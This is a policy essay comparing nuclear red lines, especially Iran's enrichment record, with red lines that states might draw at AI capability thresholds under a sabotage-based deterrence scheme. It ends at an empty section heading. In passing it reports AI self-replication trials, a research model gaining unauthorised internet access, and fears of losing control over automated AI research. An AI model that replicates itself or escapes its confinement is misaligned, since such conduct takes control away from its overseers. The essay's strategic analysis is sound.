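# Can AI Capability Thresholds Support Graduated Deterrence?

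## What graduated deterrence means and why AI raises the question

Graduated deterrence is a strategy in which a state sets several limits on a rival's conduct and attaches a response to each, with harsher responses for larger violations. The opposite approach is to set a single limit backed by one drastic threat. British and American strategists argued over the two approaches in the 1950s, when they feared a Soviet attack and the drastic threat was nuclear war. The choice has come up again since 2025 because some strategists now want states to deter each other from building AI systems powerful enough to dominate or endanger everyone else.

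### The parts of a deterrent threat

A state deters a rival from an action by making it expect that the action will fail or do the rival more harm than good. The deterring state needs a line, meaning an act or condition it will not accept. The line is a red line if the state announces that crossing it will trigger a response, or if the rival understands this without an announcement. The state also needs a threat, the means to carry it out, and the will to do so even when that hurts the state itself.

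A rival has most reason to doubt a state's will to carry out a threat. Military planners traditionally study what an enemy can do rather than what it intends, but the economist Thomas Schelling objected in *The Art of Commitment* that "deterrence is about intentions", and that a state's hardest task is communicating its own. A rival that discounts a threat is not necessarily reckless, because governments sometimes bluff. They also make sincere threats and then change their minds when the time comes to act, since many territories are not worth a war.

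Assurance is the promise, implicit in every threat, that the deterring state will leave the rival alone if it complies. This promise is easy to overlook, but the threat doesn't work without it, because a rival that expects an attack whatever it does gains nothing by holding back. *Deterrence concepts and approaches* (2021) states the general condition that each side must believe it can gain more by complying than by trying to take what it wants.

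A threat can work by denial or by punishment. Denial makes the forbidden action fail, as a lock does to a burglary. Punishment imposes a separate penalty, such as a prison sentence, even if the action succeeded at first. A state can make a punishment proportionate to the offence, but denial has to be strong enough to stop the action, however small the offence seems.

### Massive retaliation and the case against it

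On 12 January 1954 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, set out the Eisenhower administration's defence policy to the Council on Foreign Relations in New York. His argument in *The Evolution of Foreign Policy* (Dulles, 1954) was largely about money. To meet every attack where it happened, the United States had to be ready to fight in the Arctic and the tropics, on land, at sea and in the air. Security already cost more than $50 billion a year, with projected deficits of $9 billion for 1953 and $11 billion for 1954. Dulles compared national defence to home security, where people lock their doors but rely on the community to punish thieves instead of putting an armed guard in every home. The administration had therefore decided to depend mainly on "a great capacity to retaliate, instantly", by means and at places of its own choosing.

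In deterrence terms, Dulles was shifting the emphasis from denial to punishment. Local defence would continue, but he did not believe it could ever contain the communist world's land armies by itself. He had put the idea more bluntly to voters, saying that aggressors should expect to "lose in punishment more than they can gain by aggression", as quoted in American Foreign Relations' *Deterrence*.

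The doctrine took its name, massive retaliation, from Dulles's phrase "massive retaliatory power". He soon complained that people had misread him. According to TIME's *Strategy*, he told reporters he had never said the United States would retaliate instantly, only that it must have the capacity to. That is a fair reading of the speech, since "means of our choosing" can include small ones, although the administration was cutting those smaller means.

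Teaching American History's *Observations on Massive Retaliation* (1954), an unsigned critique from March of that year, focused on those cuts, which included three Army divisions and 100,000 naval personnel. Until then the United States could answer a local attack in three ways: do nothing, resist on the spot, or strike the attacker's homeland with atomic bombs. Cutting conventional forces weakened the second option and left a choice between doing nothing and using the bomb. The critic added that atomic retaliation deters reliably only while one side has a monopoly or a vast superiority, and that an aggressor might want a local prize enough to run the risk anyway. The threat of bombing Moscow also did not address dangers that involved no open attack, such as a communist revolution in Italy or Indochina.

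William Kaufmann, a political scientist at Princeton, gave the objection its best-known form in his essay "The Requirements of Deterrence". A threat deters a rival only if the rival believes that the state making it can carry it out and would choose to, despite the retaliation it would suffer. The rival won't believe that a state would choose nuclear war over a small provocation, so it acts anyway, and the state must either back down or start a catastrophe over something minor.

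A Cold War article in Air & Space Forces Magazine applied the problem to Berlin. It imagined that the United States could deter a direct attack on itself but had prepared little for anything less, while the Soviet Union gradually tightened its control over the city. American diplomats would hint that something very violent might follow, but they would be afraid to say what, because no specific threat would be credible. The gradual pace is important because no single Soviet step would seem to justify a world war.

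The phrase "graduated deterrence" is associated with Rear Admiral Sir Anthony Buzzard, who headed British naval intelligence until 1954. He argued that the West should respond in proportion to the threat, using small atomic weapons on the battlefield against an invading army and reserving the hydrogen bomb for an attack that left no other answer. *The H-Bomb* (Buzzard, Slessor and Lowenthal, 1956), published in *International Affairs*, presented massive retaliation and graduated deterrence as alternatives in its subtitle. Sir John Slessor, a former head of the Royal Air Force, had defended Dulles's doctrine of massive retaliation two years earlier. Yet the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, listed both Slessor and Buzzard among those who thought general war could end only in mutual extinction. That belief is compatible with either policy, because the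 prospect of mutual extinction may deter all aggression, or the threat of total war may not be believed in response to minor aggression.

The idea reached the House of Commons that February. George Brown, speaking for the Labour opposition, reported that the defence minister, Sir Walter Monckton, had raised two objections: Britain could not be sure that the other side would follow suit or that it could keep up the necessary forces itself (Hansard, 1956). Brown found neither objection convincing. He argued that without a middle option, Britain might have to choose between defeat by larger conventional forces and use of the "ultimate deterrent", and that having a middle option did not rule out the ultimate one later. He admitted that he did not know enough to declare the policy right. He also expected it to save money by letting Britain shed some conventional forces, though Dulles had defended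 massive retaliation on the same ground. The Spectator's *Undeterred* (1956) took Brown's side that week and complained that nobody had yet properly charted "the no man's land between conventional and nuclear warfare".

The better of Monckton's two points was that a limited response stays limited only if the rival also recognises the limit and keeps to it. The critics of massive retaliation still won the political argument. Eisenhower's opponents took up Buzzard's idea under the name "flexible response", as American Foreign Relations recounts, and the 1960 presidential election brought the debate further into public view. *The Lost Logic of Limited Nuclear Options* revives the case for limited responses in light of China's nuclear build-up, arguing that once the United States and China can destroy each other, an all-out threat on behalf of an ally leaves Washington to choose between suicide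 and surrender.

### Ladders, salami tactics and salience

Strategists of that period also used the term "escalation ladder" for an ordered set of responses from mild to severe. Herman Kahn, who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND, described the most famous one in *On Escalation* (1965). It has 44 rungs, beginning in a diplomatic crisis and ending in uncontrolled nuclear war. A ladder is useful because both sides can see where they stand and what comes next.

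Salami tactics reach a forbidden goal through steps that are each too small to justify a response. Schelling's example is a child who is told not to go in the water. He sits on the bank and puts his feet in, then stands up, then wades. A state whose only threat is drastic is very vulnerable to these tactics, and smaller responses are one possible remedy.

A limit is salient when it stands out from the alternatives, so that each side expects the other to observe it. Schelling asked people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate, and many chose Grand Central Station at noon. "No nuclear weapons" is a salient limit in war, unlike "only a few nuclear weapons".

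### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects behind them. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear "mutual assured destruction". Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

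Their argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. Suppose one state is about to build it. If that state loses control of the system, every other state is in danger too. If it keeps control, it can speed up all its later military research and might find a way to neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces, such as by locating every submarine or building a missile defence that works. The rivals' survival is at stake in both cases, so they have a reason to stop the project even before knowing whether its builders are competent or well-meaning.

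This argument is strong for the end point of AI development but weaker for the stages before it. Its second branch holds only if the AI is powerful, as Hendrycks and colleagues state. If a state's AI makes its scientists somewhat more productive and stays under its control, that state does not yet threaten anyone's survival, though it moves closer to a point where it might. Rivals may also react to the attempt before seeing the result. Hendrycks and colleagues describe one pathway in which an American project keeps control of its AI and fails to reach superintelligence, but Beijing still condemns it as a severe escalation.

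They most fear fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without human direction. They call this an "intelligence recursion" and distinguish it from research in which AI only assists. They imagine an AI researcher of world-class ability that works at 100 times human pace. Ten thousand copies would supply the labour of a million people. Even if this made progress only ten times as fast, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. They judge that a state that started this process at full speed with existing safeguards would probably lose control of it.

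Some states might start such a project anyway, because a lead could last for years or indefinitely, and officials who fear falling behind might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect a voluntary pause to hold, because militaries want the capabilities that are supposed to trigger one. They propose relying on threats instead, mainly the threat of sabotage that would make the project fail, which is a form of deterrence by denial. As a last resort, the threats extend to targets outside AI.

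Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make the escalation ladder clear in advance because attacks can be misread. The victim of a cyberattack on a data centre cannot easily tell an attempt to slow one project from the start of a war. If both sides already know which actions belong to the contest over AI, and in what order, the victim has less reason to assume it is at war. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to separate destabilising projects from data centres that only run consumer services, to assure countries that they can use AI without inviting an attack.

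MAIM's example escalation ladder runs from espionage through covert and overt sabotage to strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. Its thresholds separate one kind of response from the next, but they don't specify how capable a rival's AI must be before a state escalates. Buzzard's idea covered both the size of the attack and the size of the response, whereas MAIM's ladder covers only the response. Hendrycks and colleagues seem aware of this gap, since they list defining escalation thresholds among AI's "wicked problems", which are open-ended and have no clear test of success.

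### A threat that grows by degrees

A missile launch or an army crossing a border happens at a particular time and place, so the strategists of the 1950s could spend most of their effort on the response. Their problem of degree was in the choice of response. Reginald Maudling, the minister who answered Brown in the Commons, spoke of a "vast spectrum" of nuclear weapons, from small kiloton devices to large megaton ones. With AI, the thing to be deterred is itself a matter of degree. Research can go from running 2.9 times as fast as it would without AI to 3.1 times as fast, with no distinct event when it passes 3.

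Companies, states and treaty drafters name capability thresholds, levels of AI ability at which they say something must change. A company that tests its own models can use a test score as the threshold. A rival state without access to those models has to infer their capability from indicators it can observe from outside, such as chips or electricity use.

Full automation of research may also lack a clear threshold, even though in principle a human either directs the research or does not, because human direction can decline gradually. A laboratory's staff might choose every experiment one year, approve a weekly list the next, and later read only a monthly summary of what the machines have done. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar process in the economy and the armed forces, where people hand over authority through a series of small, apparently sensible decisions.

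In a hypothetical case, state A wants to deter state B from fully automating AI research and considers four red lines. The figures are illustrative assumptions. The speeds compare B's AI research with what the same researchers would achieve without AI.

| Line | B's AI research (assumed) | Time B needs for a year of unaided progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI makes it 1.5 times as fast | 8 months |
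| 2 | AI makes it 3 times as fast | 4 months |
| 3 | AI makes it 10 times as fast | about 5 weeks |
| 4 | No human directs it | depends on the speed at that point |

Line 4 is not measured on the same scale as the other lines, because B could remove its human directors when its research runs at three times the unaided speed, or still have them at twenty times.

A could announce line 4 alone and threaten to wreck B's data centres if B crosses it. But B might doubt that A would risk a war over who signs off on experiments. And if B is already past line 3, each month A spends deciding gives B at least ten months of progress. A could instead attach a mild response to line 1 and harsher ones to the later lines, so that it never has to threaten a war over a modest gain in speed. A would then have to tell from outside whether B's research runs at 1.4 or 1.6 times the unaided speed, and B would have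 to believe that A cares about the difference.

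## Four tests of a red line, and how nuclear red lines fared

A state that believes its rival would fight to enforce a red line can still get around it by making a move that advances its goal but isn't clearly a violation. The political scientist Dan Altman (2015) built a theory of crises around such moves in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*. He studied the Berlin blockade and the Cuban missile crisis and concluded that governments look for gaps in each other's red lines so that they can gain something without opening fire. Scholars had mostly treated a crisis as a contest of resolve, in which each government tries to convince the other that it is ready for war.

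The usual way to exploit a gap is a fait accompli. Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, describes a criminal who grabs a man's wallet and bets that the man will not attack him to get it back. The criminal makes no threat, so he doesn't need a credible one. In his dissertation, Altman found that two-thirds of the land grabs since 1918 targeted a grey area, either an island awkwardly placed between two countries or an ambiguous stretch of border. Most borders are not ambiguous, so this is unlikely to be chance.

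### How a rival exploits a weak line

Altman later applied the theory to nuclear programmes with Nicholas Miller, another political scientist. They consider a red line weak if it is arbitrary, imprecise, unverifiable or incomplete.

A line is arbitrary when nothing sets it apart from nearby alternatives, and so it lacks salience. A speed limit of 50 km/h is arbitrary because driving at 51 is hardly more dangerous. A rival exploits an arbitrary line by going slightly past it. The deterring state will struggle to justify a harsh response to such a small violation, and if it tolerates 51, it has no better reason to stop the rival at 52.

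If a red line is imprecise, the two sides cannot tell which acts it covers. A ban on a "nuclear weapons capability" might apply to a stock of uranium, a bomb design, or the knowledge of how to make either. A rival can do something the line may or may not cover and insist that it has kept to the limit. Precision does not depend on publicity, since a government can announce a vague limit publicly or convey an exact one in private.

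If a line is unverifiable, the rival can cross it in secret. Even a government that suspects the rival has crossed it may lack the proof to persuade its allies or its own public.

An incomplete red line leaves open another route to the same goal. A nuclear bomb can use plutonium, which a state extracts from spent reactor fuel, or highly enriched uranium. If a red line forbids only extracting plutonium, a state can respect it and still build a uranium bomb.

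All four weaknesses are matters of degree, and fixing one can make another worse. A government can make "no nuclear weapons capability" precise by replacing it with "no uranium enriched beyond 5 percent", but it then has to explain why 6 percent is intolerable. Finding a weakness in a red line that failed also doesn't prove that the weakness caused the failure, since a determined state might have crossed a perfect line too.

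### Stakes and timing

Miller returned to the subject with the policy analyst Eric Brewer in *A Redline for Iran?* (Brewer and Miller 2021), which suggests two further tests. They urged the Biden administration to decide which Iranian advances were "truly unacceptable" and worth a threat of military force. A line can be salient, exact, easy to check and complete, and still fail because a violation would harm the deterring state less than the threatened war would. Kaufmann raised the same objection to massive retaliation.

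The other test is whether the deterring state would see a violation in time to act. Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough enriched uranium for one bomb. Brewer and Miller put Iran's at about a month in December 2021 and expected it to shrink. Iran would still have needed a year or two to build a weapon that fits on a missile. But inspectors do not track that work, so outsiders would have found it much harder to detect and stop. A useful line therefore has to satisfy a simple condition:

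time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until the violation succeeds

Suppose breakout takes four weeks. A government that learns of it after one week, takes two weeks to decide and needs another two to prepare a strike will be a week late, however good its evidence is.

How long detection takes depends on inspectors' access. A commentary from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy estimated that inspectors would detect a rush toward a bomb, or "breakout," at Iran's declared sites within days. It considered a "sneakout" at a secret plant more likely, and advised Washington to protect inspectors' access before worrying about how fast a breakout could happen.

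*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a longer checklist of seven conditions for judging MAIM's threat of sabotage. The conditions cover the threat and the rival as well as the red line. The institute is a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence.

| Abecassis's condition | Closest of the six tests |
|---|---|
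| The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the line | Complete |
| The deterring state can monitor the line | Verifiable; seen in time |
| It can communicate the line clearly | Precise |
| Its ability to carry out the threat is credible | None |
| Its will to do so is credible | Worth enforcing, in part |
| The threat outweighs what the rival stands to gain | None |
| The rival responds to costs and benefits | None |

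Abecassis's conditions do not rule out arbitrary lines. A government could clearly communicate a 5 percent limit, and its rival could still see no difference between 5 and 6 percent. He considers MAIM's main fault to be its lack of clear lines that a state can monitor, so most of his criticism falls under the first three rows. Neither he nor Altman and Miller make assurance a separate test, though it mattered a great deal in Iran.

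### Why uranium enrichment suits numerical lines

About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Almost all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. The arithmetic is easiest to follow with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, of which 7 are uranium-235. The plant keeps those 7 and removes the others. (Real plants lose some uranium-235 along the way, which the table ignores.)

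| Share of uranium-235 | Typical use | Other atoms left beside the 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | Natural uranium | 993 |
| 5% | Power reactors | 133 |
| 20% | Some research reactors | 28 |
| 60% | Few peaceful uses | about 5 |
| 90% | Weapons | about 1 |

By the time the uranium is enriched to 5 percent, the plant has removed 860 of the 993 unwanted atoms. At 60 percent, it has only about four left to remove before the uranium is weapons grade. The remaining work therefore shrinks much faster than one would expect from the percentages, and a government that tolerates 60 percent has given up nearly all the warning time that a red line at 90 percent might seem to provide.

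Enrichment levels are still natural places to draw a line because they correspond to uses. Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, note that uranium enriched above 20 percent has few legitimate peaceful applications, so a state that goes further has to explain why. A limit that matches no such boundary is easier to challenge. In December 2026 Iran's mission in Vienna rejected a 3 percent ceiling as arbitrary and said that no binding treaty contained one, according to *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. Iran has an obvious interest in saying so, but its power reactor at Bushehr runs on uranium enriched to 4.5 percent, as Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports, so a 3 percent ceiling would rule out some ordinary civilian fuel.

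Uranium can also be counted. Inspectors can weigh it and take samples, and the guidelines of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, call for monthly checks on highly enriched material. Analysts can then estimate how many bombs a stock could produce. In May 2024 Iran had 142.1 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. In *Blocking the Breakout*, Gabriel Noronha (2024) counted this as enough for at least three bombs and wanted Washington to declare a red line and enforce it.

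Even for nuclear weapons, however, the numerical scale covers only one ingredient, the uranium. A state must also shape the metal, build an explosive package around it and find a way to deliver it. Hymans and Gratias argue that a line drawn at the material assumes that having enough uranium for a bomb is practically equivalent to having a bomb. Levite and Dalton report that experts have not agreed on how to define or measure the nuclear threshold. They define a threshold state as one that could have at least one device within three to six months of deciding to build it.

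### Pakistan, Israel and India

In September 1984 Ronald Reagan warned Pakistan's president, Zia ul-Haq, not to enrich uranium beyond 5 percent. The limit was exact but hard to check because Pakistan did not let international inspectors into its enrichment plant. American officials relied on intelligence, and within about two years they concluded that Pakistan was over the limit. The administration kept sending aid. It was arming the Afghan resistance against the Soviet Union through Pakistan, and it did not think the line was worth enforcing if that meant giving up the war effort. Aid stopped only in 1990, after the Soviet army had left Afghanistan, when President George H. W. Bush declined to certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device.

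Washington's red line for Israel ended up near the end of the process of developing a weapon. Israel had promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In 1968, during talks over the sale of fighter aircraft, the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, argued that a weapon nobody had tested or announced did not count as introduced. Levite and Dalton recount that US intelligence already believed Israel could assemble a weapon very quickly, by connecting the "last wires". In 1969, the two governments reached a tacit understanding that Israel would neither test nor declare a weapon.

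A nuclear test is a good red line by most standards. It is salient and precise, and seismometers can usually detect it. But the line is incomplete, because a state can build an arsenal without testing. Outside experts generally assume that Israel did so, although Israel has never confirmed it.

India found a different gap when it exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and called the explosion peaceful. The device worked on the same physics as a bomb, but the label made it less clear that India had acquired a weapon. Levite and Dalton date India's decision to manufacture weapons to the late 1980s or early 1990s. In the 1990s India and Pakistan were both a "screwdriver turn away" from a bomb, meaning they had the components and could assemble them in hours or days. A red line at assembly would be clear but hard to enforce, because no foreign government could count on noticing the work and stopping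 it within hours.

Earlier and more visible red lines had some success. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up plans for extracting plutonium, and both did. A plutonium plant is large and has a recognisable purpose, so a ban on it is fairly precise and easy to check. But South Korea and Taiwan depended on American protection, which Washington could threaten to withdraw, and it has no such leverage over a hostile rival.

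About thirty states explored nuclear weapons between the 1950s and the 1980s, by Levite and Dalton's count, and most stopped short or turned back. The famous failures are therefore a poor sample of how often pressure works, but they are more useful for showing how a red line fails. An early line leaves time to respond, but a violation may seem too minor to fight over, while a late line protects something worth fighting for but leaves little time to act. This trade-off is a good argument for having several lines, and Iran's programme passed a series of possible ones.

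### Iran's climb to 60 percent

In 2012 Barack Obama's line was that Iran must not have a nuclear weapon, while Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, wanted to deny it even the capability to build one. Neither line was precise. *The Thin Red Line* (Tandler, 2012) reported in February that people were still speculating about exactly where Obama's line was. *Crossing the Red Line* (Robinson, Diehl and Pack) describes how Netanyahu tried to be more precise that September. At the United Nations, he drew a red line on a chart to mark the stage of enrichment that Iran must not pass, with an implied threat of military action. He meant the point at which Iran would have enough uranium enriched to 20 percent to make one bomb after further enrichment. Analysts commonly put that amount at about 240 kilograms.

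Iran stayed below that amount by converting part of its stock into reactor fuel. Netanyahu's line literally held, and capping the stock was a real gain. But the line did not prevent Iran from installing more centrifuges, which shorten breakout time just as a larger stock does. Michael Singh (2012), in *Defining Our Red Lines*, cited an estimate in October that Iran was as little as two to four months from having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, and observed that it had got there carefully.

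The lines had also moved. The American Interest's *Why Red Lines Are a Bad Idea for Dealing with Iran* (2012) argued that the constant shifting made the governments drawing the lines less credible to the Gulf states as well as Iran. Iran may see a limit that its opponents abandon and redraw further on as permission to continue. Graduated deterrence would have penalised Iran for crossing the first line instead of moving the line.

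The 2015 nuclear deal came closer to a working set of modest limits. It capped enrichment at 3.67 percent and the stock of enriched uranium at 300 kilograms. *Seeing Red in Trump's Iran Strategy* (Brewer and Nephew, 2019) explains that with these and other restrictions, Iran would have needed a year to make enough material for a bomb. Inspectors also had better access to watch for an attempt, and they could detect even trivial excesses. In November 2016 they reported that Iran had slightly too much heavy water, a material used in certain reactors, and Iran shipped some abroad. Both sides had something to lose, because Iran had received sanctions relief in return for the limits.

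Donald Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018 and reimposed the sanctions. A year later Iran announced that it would stop observing some of the restrictions. It enriched uranium past the deal's 3.67 percent limit in July 2019, and reached 20 percent in January 2021 and 60 percent that April. Brewer and Nephew describe the administration's awkward position in 2019, when it insisted that the limits were important even though it had left the deal that set them. The administration also had few mild penalties to add for each new step, because it had imposed most of its sanctions before Iran took the first one.

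Iran then went no higher than 60 percent for four years. The next obvious line was weapons-grade uranium at 90 percent, and the IAEA never reported that Iran had produced a stock of it. Iran may have held back because it feared an attack, or because its leaders only wanted to stay close to a bomb and bargain with that position, which Levite and Dalton consider a strategy in its own right. *Red Lines and Green Lights* (Lebovic 2016) criticises governments for favouring tangible indicators over the question of what a rival intends. The 60 percent level is such an indicator, and it fits both explanations. In either case, the limit on enrichment level did not restrict how much uranium Iran accumulated. Its stock at 60 percent tripled in the year after May 2024 and reached 440.9 kilograms, which the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, warned could be enough for as many as ten bombs.

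### The strikes of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in a 12-day war. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the bombing destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, which Iran had declared only on 12 June. Inspectors were due to visit that plant on the day the attack began. The two countries struck Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and hitting command posts, missile sites and other military targets.

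The bombing cut Iran's capacity to enrich uranium, but it also ended the IAEA's counts of Iran's stockpile. By November 2026 Iran had not let inspectors into any of the bombed sites, and the Associated Press reported that the IAEA did not know the exact location of the Isfahan plant or whether it held nuclear material. The figure of 440.9 kilograms is an estimate for 13 June 2025. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency cannot establish the stockpile's present size, composition or location. An outside government could now announce an exact limit in kilograms but could not tell whether Iran had exceeded it.

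Iran told the IAEA that talks on inspections could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks. This may be a convenient excuse, but it also illustrates the problem of assurance. Israel and the United States had never promised to leave Iran alone if it stayed at 60 percent enrichment, and they attacked it at that level. A government in Iran's position could conclude that stopping short of 90 percent had not protected it. Some Iranian politicians appear to be reconsidering. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that members of parliament have debated leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Stephen N R's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* notes that Iran has raised the prospect of enriching to 90 percent.

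No government fully tried graduated lines on Iran, so this record doesn't show that they fail. None announced limits at 5, 20 and 60 percent enrichment with a response to each and then carried the responses out. Altman and Miller left the effect of incremental punishments on incremental violations to future research. The Iranian case is evidence against a weaker policy, in which governments draw lines one at a time and decide on the response after the violation. It also shows that a severe response can destroy the access on which the remaining lines depend, which is a danger for any escalation ladder.

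### How far the comparison with AI holds

A uranium sample has the same percentage of uranium-235 whoever measures it. The speed-up from AI can't be measured this way, because nobody sees the research that would have happened without AI. Even state B's own managers could disagree about whether AI has made research two or three times as fast. Abecassis also points out that AI capabilities advance together. A model that a company builds to write better software will probably be better at AI research too, so AI has no equivalent of the gap between reactor fuel and weapons-grade uranium.

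A count of AI models would also be much less informative than a count of kilograms of enriched uranium. Uranium enriched to 60 percent stays at 60 percent until someone puts it back through centrifuges, and nobody can copy it. Developers can copy a trained model in the time it takes to transfer a file, and they can make it more capable with further training or better software around it.

Breakout time carries over to AI better. Abecassis describes a very short "breakout" distance between acceptable uses of AI, such as autonomous software development, and a decisive military advantage. In the hypothetical case, the time available to A depends on where it draws the line for state B. Suppose A needs five weeks to detect a violation, decide what to do and act. In that time, B makes seven and a half weeks of progress if its research runs at 1.5 times the unaided speed, 15 weeks at 3 times, and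 almost a year at 10 times. The early line leaves A the most room for a slow response, but A would also be least willing to fight over it.

The closest AI equivalent to a kilogram of uranium is probably a chip. A small number of factories make chips, which stay where they are installed and use a lot of electricity in large numbers. Abecassis would draw red lines at chip manufacture or the concentration of computing power in data centres, and he accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. But while testing a uranium sample shows how close it is to weapons grade, the same chip can switch within a day from running a consumer chatbot to training its successor.

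## Choosing the AI capabilities at which to draw lines

State A worries about state B's chips only because of what AI running on them might do, so A has to decide which ability it won't accept before it decides what to watch. AI companies, a Chinese laboratory and several groups of scientists have already published thresholds it could use. Most concern the same four abilities: helping people make biological weapons, attacking computer systems, spreading without human help, and doing AI research.

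However, companies wrote their thresholds for a different purpose. A company whose model crosses a threshold usually adds safeguards and then releases the model anyway. A red line between states has to hold even when a government looks for loopholes in it.

### Biological weapons, cyberattacks and replication

Companies usually set their biological threshold at the point where a model could help people with "basic technical backgrounds" create and deploy a weapon, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds a higher level for a model that could help an expert develop a dangerous new biological agent. Evaluators can test for the lower level by having novices work through a simulation of the key steps in an attack, some with the model and some without, and comparing how often each group succeeds.

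That threshold is about as measurable as any AI threshold, but it suits a dispute between states badly because B's government already employs trained biologists and so gains little from a model that helps beginners. A would mainly fear that thieves will steal the model or that B will release it carelessly. A can address that by asking B to guard the model, without forbidding B to have the capability.

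A rival's skill at breaking into computers threatens A much more directly. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects the thresholds that companies had published by January 2026. Several refer to zero-day exploits, which are attacks through a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

| Developer and level | What the model can do |
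|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automatically find and exploit useful flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical | Build zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems "without human intervention", or devise and run new kinds of attack from a goal alone |
| Anthropic | "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" |
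| Google | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Amazon | Let a "moderately skilled actor" find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation |

Where these lines fall depends almost entirely on how their adjectives are interpreted. Jackson and colleagues want quantitative thresholds, so that developers can tell when they are getting close, and they find that company thresholds typically have little connection to specific threats. They also describe an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. A and B could argue for months about whether that counts as automating a whole operation. A would also be forbidding something that its own intelligence agencies presumably want.

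Replication looks more promising at first, because copying a file is a discrete event. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025 by more than 200 prominent people and organisations, urged governments to agree on clear and verifiable red lines by the end of 2026. It left the choice of lines to governments, but one of its examples is a ban on AI systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation.

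In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported that two openly available models, from Meta and Alibaba, copied themselves in 50 and 90 percent of trials. The researchers had given each model tools and told it to replicate on a machine they controlled, which is far less demanding than surviving on the internet while people try to switch it off. Governments carried on as before, which is understandable because a red line defined as "can replicate" covers both cases. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists replication among the abilities the company is still studying, without a firm threshold.

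The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, uses a yellow line as an early warning and a red line to mark intolerable risk. A developer whose model crosses the yellow line strengthens its safeguards and restricts who can use the model. If the model crosses the red line, the developer suspends development or deployment. This is closer to graduated lines with graduated responses than anything the American companies have written, although the developer is responding to its own model and not to a rival's.

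When the laboratory tested recent models in July 2025, it found that none had crossed a red line. Some reasoning models had crossed the yellow line for self-replication, but no model had crossed it for cyberattack or uncontrolled AI research. The laboratory could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical weapons.

### What developers did near their thresholds

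American developers had faced the same problem. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for chemical and biological weapons. That July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, again without definitive evidence.

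A company can treat a capability threshold as crossed when it is unsure, because the result is some extra security and a filter that occasionally blocks a biologist's legitimate request. A state can't use the same rule for deterrence, which depends on assuring the rival that it will be spared if it complies. If state A sabotaged a data centre whenever it could not rule out a violation, state B would lose that assurance and gain nothing by complying.

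Thresholds have also changed as models approached them. Anthropic's 2025 policy set one threshold at fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. By February 2026, according to its *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card*, the model had done so well on most of the automated tests that they could no longer rule this out, and the company relied on a survey of its own staff. Anthropic later discussed a different measure, a doubling of the overall pace of progress. The change may be justified, since the work of an entry-level researcher is a strange measure once AI has altered that work. But a rival that sees a threshold change just as someone reaches it can't easily tell whether the change improves the definition or weakens the commitment. The shifting lines on Iranian enrichment caused the same problem.

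OpenAI's most drastic stop was a pause in training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. It followed an accident in which a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). No test score triggered the pause. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks in late November over worries about AI improving itself, as Faisal reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026).

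An escape is a salient event with a date, unlike a gradual gain in ability. Even so, A could probably use incidents as red lines only with great care. B's laboratory would learn of an escape first and might be the only one to know, so if A punished B for it, B would have a reason to hide the next one.

### Automated AI research

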